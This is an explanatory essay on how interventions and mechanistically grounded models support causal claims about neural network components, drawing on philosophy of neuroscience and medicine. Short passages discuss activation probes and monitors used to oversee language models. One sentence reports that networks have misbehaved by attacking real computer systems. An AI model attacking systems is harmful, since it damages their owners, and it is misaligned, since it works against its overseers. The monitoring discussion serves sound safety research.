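# Mechanistic grounding and fitted models as evidence for causal claims about neural network components

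## Two kinds of model of a network component

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical operations joined together. Engineers decide how the operations connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside them, called weights, until the outputs match the training examples well. No programmer writes down the method by which the finished network gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method by examining the network's internal parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that such work must look inside the network as well as at its inputs and outputs, and must support its causal claims with experiments that change what is inside.

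Causal claims about network components usually take the form "this part causes that behaviour", and each relies on a model in the scientific sense, a simplified description of the network. (AI developers also call the network itself a model, but here the word means only the description.) A purely fitted model only has to reproduce what the network does, while a mechanistically grounded model also has to match the network's internal parts and how they affect one another. The dispute is about how much meeting this extra requirement adds to the evidence that a part causes a behaviour.

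### Components, activations and circuits

A component is an internal part of a network that a researcher can measure and change. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as something that takes in a signal, processes it and produces an activation. The activation is the number or list of numbers that the component outputs for a given input. The smallest component in common use is the neuron, whose activation is a single number. A layer contains many neurons. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of linking a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake").

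A component can also be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted mix of many neurons' activations. Much of the field moved from neurons to learned directions because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. That move is still open to challenge. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so a small number of strong activations seem to account for most of its predictive performance. This makes neurons easier to study than many researchers had assumed, though directions may still be the better unit for some behaviours.

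The components of a network form a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows are the activations that pass between them. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. It is therefore a hypothesis about the network, even when its diagram looks like a wiring plan.

### Changing one part and running the network again

Observing activations is a poor way to find causes. Kadem and Zheng write that researchers first treated attention weights, the numbers that show which words a head draws on, as explanations of a network's decisions. Experiments in 2019 then showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions. In other tests, removing the words that received the most attention often made little difference.

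Researchers turned instead to interventions, which set a component's activation to a chosen value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The most common kind is ablation, which removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the standard notation *do*(*S* ← *ā*), which means that the experimenter sets every component in the set *S* to its average *ā*, regardless of the value the earlier layers would have produced. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies in the activation that the component had on another input.

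Cirillo and colleagues give a simple example of the copying method. Their network classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies over time. They ran it on the sound of a vacuum cleaner, which it classified correctly, and saved the activation of one processing module in the first block of layers. Then, while running it on the sound of rain, they overwrote that module's activation with the saved one. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Overwriting only the corresponding module in the second block, or only the one in the third, changed the answer in the same way. For this pair of sounds, any one of three early modules can carry enough information to decide the answer, though the experiment doesn't show what each module computes.

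Ablating a component by setting its activation to zero can put the network in a state that never arises in ordinary use, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. The resulting damage may then have little to do with the component's normal role. Replacing the activation with its average is less disruptive. The rest of the network also reacts to an ablation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work in which later components partly compensated for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varied from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own contribution with the response of later components.

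Artificial networks still have several advantages over brains as experimental subjects, which the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) sets out. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs without noise. They can also read the strength of every connection, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would lack the strengths. Neuroscientists can silence or excite nerve cells with light, but electrodes eventually have to come out and the cells change over time. An artificial network stays the same, so any laboratory with a copy can repeat an experiment on exactly the same neuron. For example, researchers at different institutions know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image network, as a car detector. In neuroscience, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) proposes testing the field's tools on artificial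 networks, where everything can be inspected, to see whether the tools give meaningful answers.

All this requires access to the weights and activations, which people outside the company that runs a network often lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that even with access, researchers know every multiplication in a network exactly but still cannot say what method the multiplications implement. To do that, they need a model with far fewer parts than the network.

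### What the variables stand for, and where the numbers come from

A fitted model has parameters chosen to reproduce data, and its variables need not correspond to parts of the network. The simplest example is a curve drawn through a set of inputs and outputs. A mechanistically grounded model assigns its variables to identified parts of the network, and its equations are meant to match the causal relations among those parts. The idea of mechanistic grounding comes from the philosophy of science. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanism in this sense is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Some philosophers hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto such a mechanism, but others dispute this.

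The two definitions are easy to confuse because one concerns what a model's variables refer to and the other concerns how its parameter values were set. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) concedes that the line between mechanistic and merely descriptive models is hard to draw, and bases it on whether people take a model's components to represent real biological ones. By that criterion, a model can be mechanistic even if its parameters are fitted to data. Ecologists routinely use such models. *Mechanistic models for panel data* (2025), for example, analyses experiments on four interacting species with a model whose terms stand for biological processes and whose parameters are estimated statistically. It also gives a warning that applies well beyond ecology. If some biological detail in the model is wrong, the estimates may absorb the error,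 and a causal reading of them will then mislead even though the model fits the data well.

Neural networks supply a clear case of a model that refers to real parts and is fitted all the same. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, wanted to know how much each component contributes to a network's answer on a given image. In one of their set-ups the network was a small image classifier with 2,306 filters, the pattern-detecting units of such a network. They switched off a random tenth of the filters and recorded the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one. They repeated this 50,000 times with different random tenths and fitted a linear regression to the results:

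margin ≈ *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if filter *i* is intact and 0 if it is off, and *w*ᵢ is its estimated contribution. Every variable represents a real part of the network, but the weights all come from a regression. When Shah and colleagues switched off new combinations of filters, the regression's estimates tracked the true margins more closely than those of four competing methods did.

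It is less clear whether this regression also counts as mechanistically grounded. It has no term for how one filter feeds another, and its developers say that a simple sum is the wrong form for a network full of interactions. It predicts the causal effect of removing parts but leaves out the route by which that effect reaches the output. "Fitted" and "grounded" are therefore better thought of as properties that a model can have together and to different degrees than as separate categories.

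### A network with two components

The smallest network that shows the difference has an input *x*, two components and an output:

*h*₁ = *x*  
*h*₂ = *x*  
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

With *x* = 3, both components have the activation 3 and the output is 6.

Suppose a researcher records only the network's inputs and outputs. The model *y* = 2*x* fits them perfectly for any input. It doesn't include *h*₁, and it would fit just as well if the network had a single component that doubled its input. A colleague also records *h*₁ and regresses the output on it. The result, *y* = 2·*h*₁, also fits perfectly, and it looks like a discovery about the mechanism because it includes a real component and uses its true activation.

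Now set *h*₁ to 0 and leave *x* at 3. The other component still has the activation 3, so the output is 3. The regression predicts 0. The model *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, together with the equation *h*₂ = *x*, predicts 3. Copying in the value that *h*₁ takes on another input gives the same verdict:

| | *x* = 3, nothing changed | *x* = 3, *h*₁ set to 0 | *x* = 3, *h*₁ copied from a run with *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
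| The network itself | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| *y* = 2*x* | 6 | no *h*₁ to set | no *h*₁ to set |
| *y* = 2·*h*₁ | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The regression fails because *h*₁ and *h*₂ always move together when nobody intervenes, so the coefficient 2 attributes *h*₂'s effect to *h*₁. A model that names a part must also correctly describe how the output depends on that part.

More data from undisturbed runs would not have helped. Both activations equal *x* on those runs, so every model of the form *y* = *a*·*h*₁ + *b*·*h*₂ with *a* + *b* = 2 fits them perfectly. That includes the correct pair (1, 1), the regression above (2, 0), and others such as (5, −3). A single intervention is enough to determine the coefficients. With *h*₁ set to 0 and *x* at 3, the output is 3, so 3*b* = 3. This gives *b* = 1 and, since *a* + *b* = 2, *a* = 1. Fitting a regression to data that included this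 intervention would also give the correct equation, so the error in *y* = 2·*h*₁ came from the lack of interventions in the data rather than from the use of regression.

Real networks are harder to analyze than this one. Kadem and Zheng describe two attention heads that do the same job, so removing either one alone changes little, but removing both changes a great deal. Someone who ablates heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

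### Editing, monitoring and relying on a part

A wrong claim about a dependency does no harm as long as nobody changes the network and the inputs stay familiar, but it causes problems when someone acts on it.

Editing is the best-studied case. Language models hold facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and engineers would like to correct a fact by changing the right weights. They have used causal tracing to find where to make the change. The experimenter adds random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the network no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers hold the fact.

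Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this advice on 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

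Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one network but only 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better in places with stronger tracing effects in the speech-and-text networks it studied. The location can also change with the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the tests in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for different wordings.

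Causal tracing still shows that restoring an activation at a certain layer brings the answer back, but it does not show that changing the weights at that layer is the best way to replace the answer. These are different dependencies, and they coincide in some networks but not in others.

Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, for instance whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Its inputs are real activations and its parameters are fitted. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when the text changed from short to long, so a close tie to the activations was not enough to make those probes reliable on unfamiliar input. They built new designs that handle the change, and their findings informed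 the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

The demand for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic has turned much of its interpretability research towards monitors that inspect activations, partly because newer networks can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The same team investigates the causes of its networks' misbehaviour, which has included attacks on real computer systems. An investigator who had only *y* = 2·*h*₁ to go on would advise switching off *h*₁, which would remove only half of the output.

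## Whether a model must name real parts to explain

Neuroscientists faced this problem before AI researchers did. They had equations that closely fitted recordings from nerve cells and measurements of behaviour, but nobody could say which parts of the tissue the terms stood for. In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a rule for deciding when such equations explain something, and philosophers have argued over it ever since.

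### A rule with two clauses

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind that phenomenon. They call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A model that fails it merely redescribes the phenomenon. Under 3M, the model's variables must correspond to components of the mechanism or to the activities, properties or organisation of those components, and the dependencies between variables, usually written as equations, must correspond to causal relations among the components.

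The small network from the previous section, with *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = *x* and *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, shows why 3M needs both clauses. The model *y* = 2*x* has no variable for any component, so it fails the clause on variables. The regression *y* = 2·*h*₁ includes a real component but misrepresents how the output depends on it, so it fails the clause on dependencies. Only *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, with *h*₂ = *x*, satisfies both.

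It is less clear how much of a model must map onto the mechanism. Kaplan, writing alone in the same year, said that a model explains "to the extent that" its variables correspond to real parts, so a model can explain partially. The joint paper lacks this qualification, and a strict reader could conclude that one uninterpretable parameter disqualifies a whole model. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reject the strict reading. They hold that a model must reveal some details of the mechanism, but that adding more does not automatically make it a better explanation.

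### Finger movements, visual cells and nerve impulses

One of Kaplan and Craver's examples, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, comes from a simple experiment. People move both index fingers from side to side in alternation and gradually speed up. At a certain speed the fingers slip into mirrored movement, and slowing down again does not bring the alternation back. The model has one variable, *φ*, which is 0 when the movements mirror each other and π when they alternate:

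d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*

Substituting *φ* = π + *ε*, where *ε* is a small disturbance to alternation, reduces the equation to d*ε*/d*t* ≈ (*a* − 4*b*)*ε*, so the disturbance dies away only while 4*b* is larger than *a*. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller ratio *b*/*a*. Alternation becomes unstable once the ratio drops below 1/4, whereas mirrored movement is stable at every speed. The model therefore predicts the switch from alternating to mirrored movement. But *φ* is a property of the fingers, and *a* and *b* do not measure anything in the nerves or muscles, so Kaplan and Craver class the model as a compact description of behaviour.

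Their second example concerns cells in the retina that respond to light in the middle of a small patch and are less active when light falls on the ring around it. The difference-of-Gaussians model represents this sensitivity as a narrow bell curve minus a wide one:

*R*(*r*) = *A* exp(−*r*²/*α*²) − *B* exp(−*r*²/*β*²), with *β* > *α*

Here *r* is the distance from the middle of the patch. The curve fits recordings well, but on its own it doesn't describe the cells that send input to the one under study. It begins to explain the pattern once physiologists can link the two bell curves to excitatory and inhibitory inputs from particular cells.

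The Hodgkin-Huxley equations of 1952 are harder to classify. They describe how the voltage *V* across a nerve cell's membrane changes during an impulse, with separate terms for the flow of sodium and of potassium. The potassium term is *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *E*ₖ), where *g*ₖ is the membrane's maximum conductance to potassium, *E*ₖ is the voltage at which the flow stops, and *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with voltage. The fourth power would make sense if potassium could pass only when four particles were all in the right position, each with probability *n*. Hodgkin and Huxley had no direct evidence of such particles. They chose the form to fit measurements from squid nerves and warned that the good fit did not confirm the picture.

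Craver concluded that the equations did not explain the changes in conductance, because terms such as "activation" were placeholders for an unknown process. The philosopher Arnon Levy replied that the equations are meant to describe the combined effect of many small parts, and Cao and Yamins (2021) side with him in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They add that everyone in the dispute agrees that if *n* and the related variables stand for subunits of the channels that let ions through, the model is mechanistic.

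Biologists later found that the potassium channel has four subunits. The equation stayed the same while the evidence for its mapping improved, so nobody can tell from a formula alone whether it meets 3M. The answer also depends on which part a researcher wants to change. Setting the sodium conductance to zero in the equations abolishes the impulse, and so does pufferfish toxin, which blocks the sodium channels. A researcher would need a more detailed model to predict the effect of altering a single subunit.

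### Why reproducing the behaviour falls short

The case for 3M starts from models that reproduce a behaviour without describing the mechanism that produces it. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) mentions two examples. Ptolemy's models trace the paths of the planets across the night sky without explaining them. A machine made of Tinkertoys plays tic-tac-toe as people do, but nobody thinks that its gears explain how people play. Removing a gear would not help a doctor predict the effect of a brain injury, because a model that only "saves the phenomena" has no part that corresponds to the injured one.

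People still make this mistake with newer tools. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) examines social simulations in which language models play the people. Researchers often judge these simulations by asking human raters whether the dialogue seems believable, and some then use the simulations to try out interventions. The paper points out that believable dialogue is not evidence that the simulated people would react to a new situation for the same reasons as real people.

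The argument shows only that a model needs a given part if someone wants to know what changing that part would do. A model without internal parts can still answer what-if questions about its inputs. The argument therefore doesn't show that such a model explains nothing, which is the point critics raise.

### Explanations that skip the parts

One of the strongest counterexamples comes from the visual cortex. A cell that responds to a vertical bar responds less when a horizontal bar crosses it, even though the vertical bar is still there. In 1992 the neuroscientist David Heeger accounted for this by dividing each cell's response by the total activity of its neighbourhood:

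normalised response of cell *i* = *E*ᵢ / (*σ*² + Σ*E*)

Suppose *σ*² is 10 and the vertical bar alone drives the cell to *E*ᵢ = 10 while its neighbours are inactive. The normalised response is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. If the horizontal bar adds 20 units of activity in the neighbours, the response drops to 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25.

Heeger and his colleague Matteo Carandini at first looked for the circuit that does the dividing and proposed a specific kind of inhibition, but the effect remained when later experiments blocked that inhibition. The same equation also fit the retina, the sense of smell in flies and visual attention, apparently with different biological machinery in each. By 2012 they called normalisation a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that different circuits perform by different physical means.

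The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that more mechanistic detail would make this explanation worse, because the details differ from case to case and would obscure the operation the cases share. Its usefulness explains why the operation is shared. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to resemble each other, so neighbouring cells would send similar signals. Dividing each cell's response by their joint activity removes some of this repetition. The account also supports what-if reasoning, since a different operation would be favoured if scenes were less repetitive.

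Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, defends psychological models whose parts need not match parts of the brain. One model of sentence comprehension treats "activation" as a single limited supply, although it stands for a mixture of chemical, metabolic and structural resources. JIM, a model of object recognition, contains outright fictions, such as links with infinite speed that keep distant cells firing in step. Its designers knew such links were impossible. Weiskopf argues that these models can still explain because experiments can confirm or refute them and because they predict how performance changes under new conditions.

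Weiskopf also uses the mechanists' own standards against them. Craver had listed four marks of a real part: it has stable properties, independent methods can detect it, researchers can manipulate it, and it exists under normal conditions. Weiskopf points out that the "attentional gates" in models of categorisation meet all four, even if no particular place in the brain contains a gate. This is a good objection to the list, but a weaker defence of the claim that the gates are causes. Experimenters change attention by offering rewards or adding distractions, which act on the whole person. Such experiments show that attention matters to categorisation, but not whether it acts at the stage where the model puts it.

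In physics, fluids can be simulated with particles that hop around a regular grid, and the simulation reproduces large-scale flow even though real fluids have no grid. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such a model explains because a separate account shows why the details that distinguish the systems make no difference to their large-scale behaviour, not because the model shares features with the real system. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this cannot account for the direction of explanation. If belonging to the same class of systems were enough, a real river should explain the grid simulation just as well as the simulation explains the river. He also argues that the proposal risks becoming the view it was meant to replace, that a model explains through features it shares with its target.

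### The popped balloon

Siegel and Craver reply to critics of this sort by asking what the model should explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, helps to explain the pop because it relates the rise in temperature to the changes in pressure and volume. Mechanists such as Craver have no objection to this explanation, even though the law doesn't mention molecules. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the question in mathematical form. Siegel and Craver call the explanation of the pop etiological because it cites earlier causes. An explanation in terms of molecules is constitutive because it shows how the parts of a gas together produce the regularity. Siegel and Craver apply 3M only to constitutive explanations.

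This greatly weakens the normalisation case. Mechanists can accept an account of why brains came to use an operation as etiological, since it explains the operation by evolution, development or past experience. It does not compete with an account of how a particular circuit carries out the division. Siegel and Craver make the same reply about models that treat perception as statistical inference. Such a model can help explain why John sees a green circle on a given occasion, but not why his visual system follows the rules of statistics.

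Their reply works less well against Weiskopf. They would count a model that captures the organisation of a real memory system as a partial constitutive explanation, even if it leaves out the specific neurons. Weiskopf worries that if "organisation" covers processes spread across much of the brain, almost any successful model will count as mechanistic. This worry is smaller for an artificial network, where being able to change a part separately from the rest matters more than whether the part is in one place. A direction in activation space may involve thousands of neurons, but a researcher can still set the activation along it to an exact value and observe the effect.

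For the small network, *y* = 2*x* is enough to explain why the output rose when the input rose, but not how the network doubles its input or what *h*₁ contributes. Claims about components address these latter questions, so even a critic who accepts explanations that don't name parts has reason to ask for the parts here.

### Matching up to a permitted transformation

Cao and Yamins still require a mapping but relax what counts as a match. They asked whether artificial networks trained to recognise images can explain vision in monkeys. No such network matches a monkey's brain cell for cell, but no two monkeys' brains match that closely either, so their revised rule, 3M++, adds two conditions to the original.

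The model must first run, producing the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind that the real system receives. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails this condition because it can't take a photograph as input and produce an answer. Cao and Yamins value the condition because it rules out models that omit too much detail.

The match between model and brain must also use only the kind of transformation that scientists need to match one animal to another. For the higher visual areas they provisionally choose linear maps. The response of cell *i* in a target animal *T* to an image *x* is then a weighted sum of the responses of the cells *j* in a source animal *S*:

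*n*ᵢᵀ(*x*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *n*ⱼˢ(*x*)

Researchers compare a model with an animal by substituting the model's units for the source animal's cells. Matching cells one to one would be too strict, because experience shapes visual areas differently in each individual. Allowing arbitrary nonlinear maps would make it impossible to distinguish one visual area from another, because each area is roughly a nonlinear function of the one before it. Cao and Yamins admit that nobody has yet recorded enough cells to settle which maps to allow, and they suspect that even linear maps are too permissive in some places.

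The rule still excludes many models. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell, and it accurately predicted the cell's output on new data. The network fails 3M++ because its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell. Networks trained to classify photographs do better as models of the monkey's visual system. Their upper layers predict about half of the variation in the responses of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, or about 87% after Cao and Yamins adjust for how imperfectly one monkey's cells predict another's. Middle layers fit a middle area best, and early layers resemble early areas.

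Whether a model counts as mechanistic can depend on what it is meant to explain. Scientists describe many cells in the primary visual cortex with Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade out towards the edges. Chirimuuta cites the Gabor model as one that explains without mapping onto any mechanism, because none of its parameters refers to a part of a cell or circuit. Cao and Yamins class it as mechanistic because each unit in the model stands for a cell. Chirimuuta is asking why a cell responds as it does, whereas Cao and Yamins are describing how an area full of such cells processes an image.

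Two networks can match in this way and still respond differently to interventions. The comparisons with monkeys can miss such a difference because they use responses to images, without interventions on the monkeys or the networks. Suppose we compare the small network with a second network that has one component, *h* = 2*x*, which it passes straight to the output. Linear rules convert the activations of either network into those of the other: *h*₁ and *h*₂ each equal *h*/2, and *h* equals *h*₁ + *h*₂. Switching off *h*₁ halves the first network's output, but switching off *h* reduces the second network's output to zero. A claim about the effect of removing a component can therefore be true of one network and false of the other, even if the two match perfectly without interventions.

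The reason for loosening the match also applies only partly to neural networks. The looser match allows for differences between individual monkeys, but copies of a trained network are identical, so a claim about one component of one network doesn't have to allow for such differences. A researcher may still need a linear map because the network stores a variable across many neurons, but that is a claim about how the network works and needs its own evidence.

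### Whether a mechanism makes the claim more probable

Someone who wants to edit or monitor a network usually cares less about whether a model explains the network than about whether a causal claim is true. The debate over 3M tends to merge these two questions. Naming a real part does not make a claim correct, as *y* = 2·*h*₁ shows, and extra detail cannot by itself make a claim more probable. "*h*₁ affects the output by being added to *h*₂" is true only if "*h*₁ affects the output" is true, so the longer claim is at most as probable as the shorter one. A detailed circuit diagram without experiments behind it is still a conjecture. Weiskopf similarly argues that the mechanists' distinction between models of how a system could possibly work and models of how it actually works reflects the amount of evidence for a model.

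Philosophers of medicine have argued at length about the value of evidence that a mechanism exists. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. A well-known example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848, but many physicians remained unconvinced, partly because his explanation did not fit any mechanism of disease that they accepted. The Russo-Williamson thesis describes their reaction well but may not justify it, since Semmelweis was right about handwashing and the delay led to more deaths.

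The argument for wanting both kinds of evidence is that each covers a weakness in the other. Two things may be correlated because of a hidden common cause, and finding a mechanism between them makes that less likely. A mechanism may also have no overall effect because another one cancels it, and only measuring the outcome can reveal this. The thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a full account of how it works. One experiment can supply both kinds of evidence.

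Even a direct intervention can mislead about which parts belong to a mechanism. Siegel and Craver give the example of a patient who loses a memory capacity after surgeons remove a brain region, when the true cause is swelling in the tissue next to it. Stimulating a region may likewise bring back a memory only because the activity spreads to its neighbours. In both cases the intervention changes the outcome, but the region need not be part of the memory mechanism. Ablating a component of a neural network carries a similar risk when it pushes later components into states they never normally enter.

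Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, is much more sceptical about reasoning from mechanisms. One of his main examples is drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The doctors' picture of the mechanism had left out the drugs' other effects on the heart. Howick also notes that medicine has rightly accepted some treatments, such as general anaesthesia, without knowing how they work. He still counts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when knowledge of the mechanism is reasonably complete and the reasoning takes its complexity into account.

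The heart-drug trial is a strong argument against relying on a mechanism instead of measuring the outcome. It does little to undermine the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires both. Anaesthesia is a harder case for the thesis, because evidence of difference-making seems to have been enough on its own.

Both lessons apply to neural networks. The fact-editing experiments by Hase and colleagues followed the same pattern as the heart drugs. Causal tracing seemed to show where to edit, but its results hardly predicted which edits would work. Outcomes are much quicker to measure in a network than in a hospital, though, because a researcher can ablate a component on thousands of inputs in an afternoon. Evidence of a mechanism adds little to a claim that covers only the kinds of input and change already tested, but it adds more when the claim extends to untested cases.

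### The mechanist view in interpretability

Many writers on interpretability build the mechanist view into their definition of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, require its explanations to refer to real entities inside the network, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be open to refutation. A curve that merely fits the network's behaviour does not meet this standard, however accurate it is. A proposed circuit may also fail to meet it, so calling work "mechanistic" is no evidence that its claims are true.

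Others use the mechanist view to grade models. Zhao and colleagues propose a four-level scale for simulations that separates reproducing a phenomenon from having a plausible mechanism. A simulation moves beyond reproduction when its builders state which of its parts are supposed to correspond to which parts of the real process. Zhao and colleagues accept that comparing predictions with observed outcomes may be enough in situations that people can test, but they ask for plausible mechanisms when a simulation has to predict the effects of a new intervention. Some researchers are more pragmatic and hold that an explanation only needs to provide useful predictions.

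Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that do not require a mapping to components. They identify the mathematical function a system computes and show how computing it amounts to a capacity such as seeing depth. A proof that a neural network performs addition could be informative in this way before anyone had found the components responsible, but it would not support a claim about any one of them. Such claims need a precise account of what it means for a model's dependencies to "correspond" to causal relations, which 3M leaves open. The most developed proposal is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a proposed algorithm with matching interventions on the network.

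## Stating the causal claim and the evidence it needs

Suppose someone claims that a certain layer of a language model "handles refusal". This could mean that the layer's activations show whether the model will refuse a request. It could also mean that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or that one particular harmful reply would have been a refusal if the activations had been different. Each claim needs different evidence, so a reader has to know which one is meant before judging any experiment.

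### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association is about what one observation reveals about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention is about what happens when somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) use these examples in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They prove that, for nearly any system, data from one level cannot answer some questions at higher levels, even if more data of the same kind are collected.

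An association can run in the opposite direction to the effect of an intervention. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, simulated patients for whom a higher dose of a drug lowers blood pressure. A regression with the right additional variable recovered this effect. Another regression, with more variables, fitted the data best but predicted that pressure would rise with the dose. One of its extra variables depended on hidden causes of both the dose and the pressure, and including it created an association between them that was not due to the drug's effect. The better-fitting regression would be fine for predicting the blood pressure of patients who happen to take the drug, but dangerous for deciding whom to give it to.

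The gap between intervention and counterfactual is easier to miss. Imagine a trial in which half the treated patients recover and half the untreated patients do too. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial gives the same result either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second. Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that nobody can rerun the experiment on the treated patients to see how they would have done without treatment.

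### What exactly the experiment should estimate

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state their claims about networks in the vocabulary of causal inference. They rely mainly on three terms. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim is about. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

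The network with two components (*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = *x*, *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂) illustrates these terms. Suppose the estimand is the change in the output when a researcher sets *h*₁ to 0 and leaves *x* at 3. The intervention class is then "set *h*₁ to a chosen value and let everything else run". If the only evidence comes from undisturbed runs, the equivalence class is the family of models from earlier, *y* = *a*·*h*₁ + *b*·*h*₂ with *a* + *b* = 2. These models predict a change of −3*a*, which is −3 for the correct model but −6 for *y* = 2·*h*₁. The evidence doesn't identify the estimand, because models in the class give it different values. They all give an undisturbed output of 6, so the same evidence does identify that quantity.

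How small the equivalence class must be depends on how the finding will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate a linear remixing of the variables, because its two groups remain just as separable. Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour, may need only the right group of directions. Editing one fact requires identifying the individual variable, so a finding that is precise enough for a monitor can still be too imprecise for an edit.

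### Refusal at each level

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their main example. Let **h** be a layer's activations and **y** the network's response, either a refusal or a compliant answer.

| Level | What the researcher measures | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Whether **h** predicts refusal across labelled prompts | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | Whether the network represents or computes refusal here |
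| Intervention | How often the network refuses after the researcher sets **h** to a chosen value | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Whether a given change to **h** turns one observed harmful reply into a refusal | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

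The activations **h** are associated with refusal **y** if *p*(**y** | **h**) differs from *p*(**y**), the overall rate of refusal. Such a difference is easy to find and has more than one explanation. For instance, an earlier layer might respond to violent vocabulary and affect both **h** and the refusal by separate routes. The activations would then predict refusal without contributing to it.

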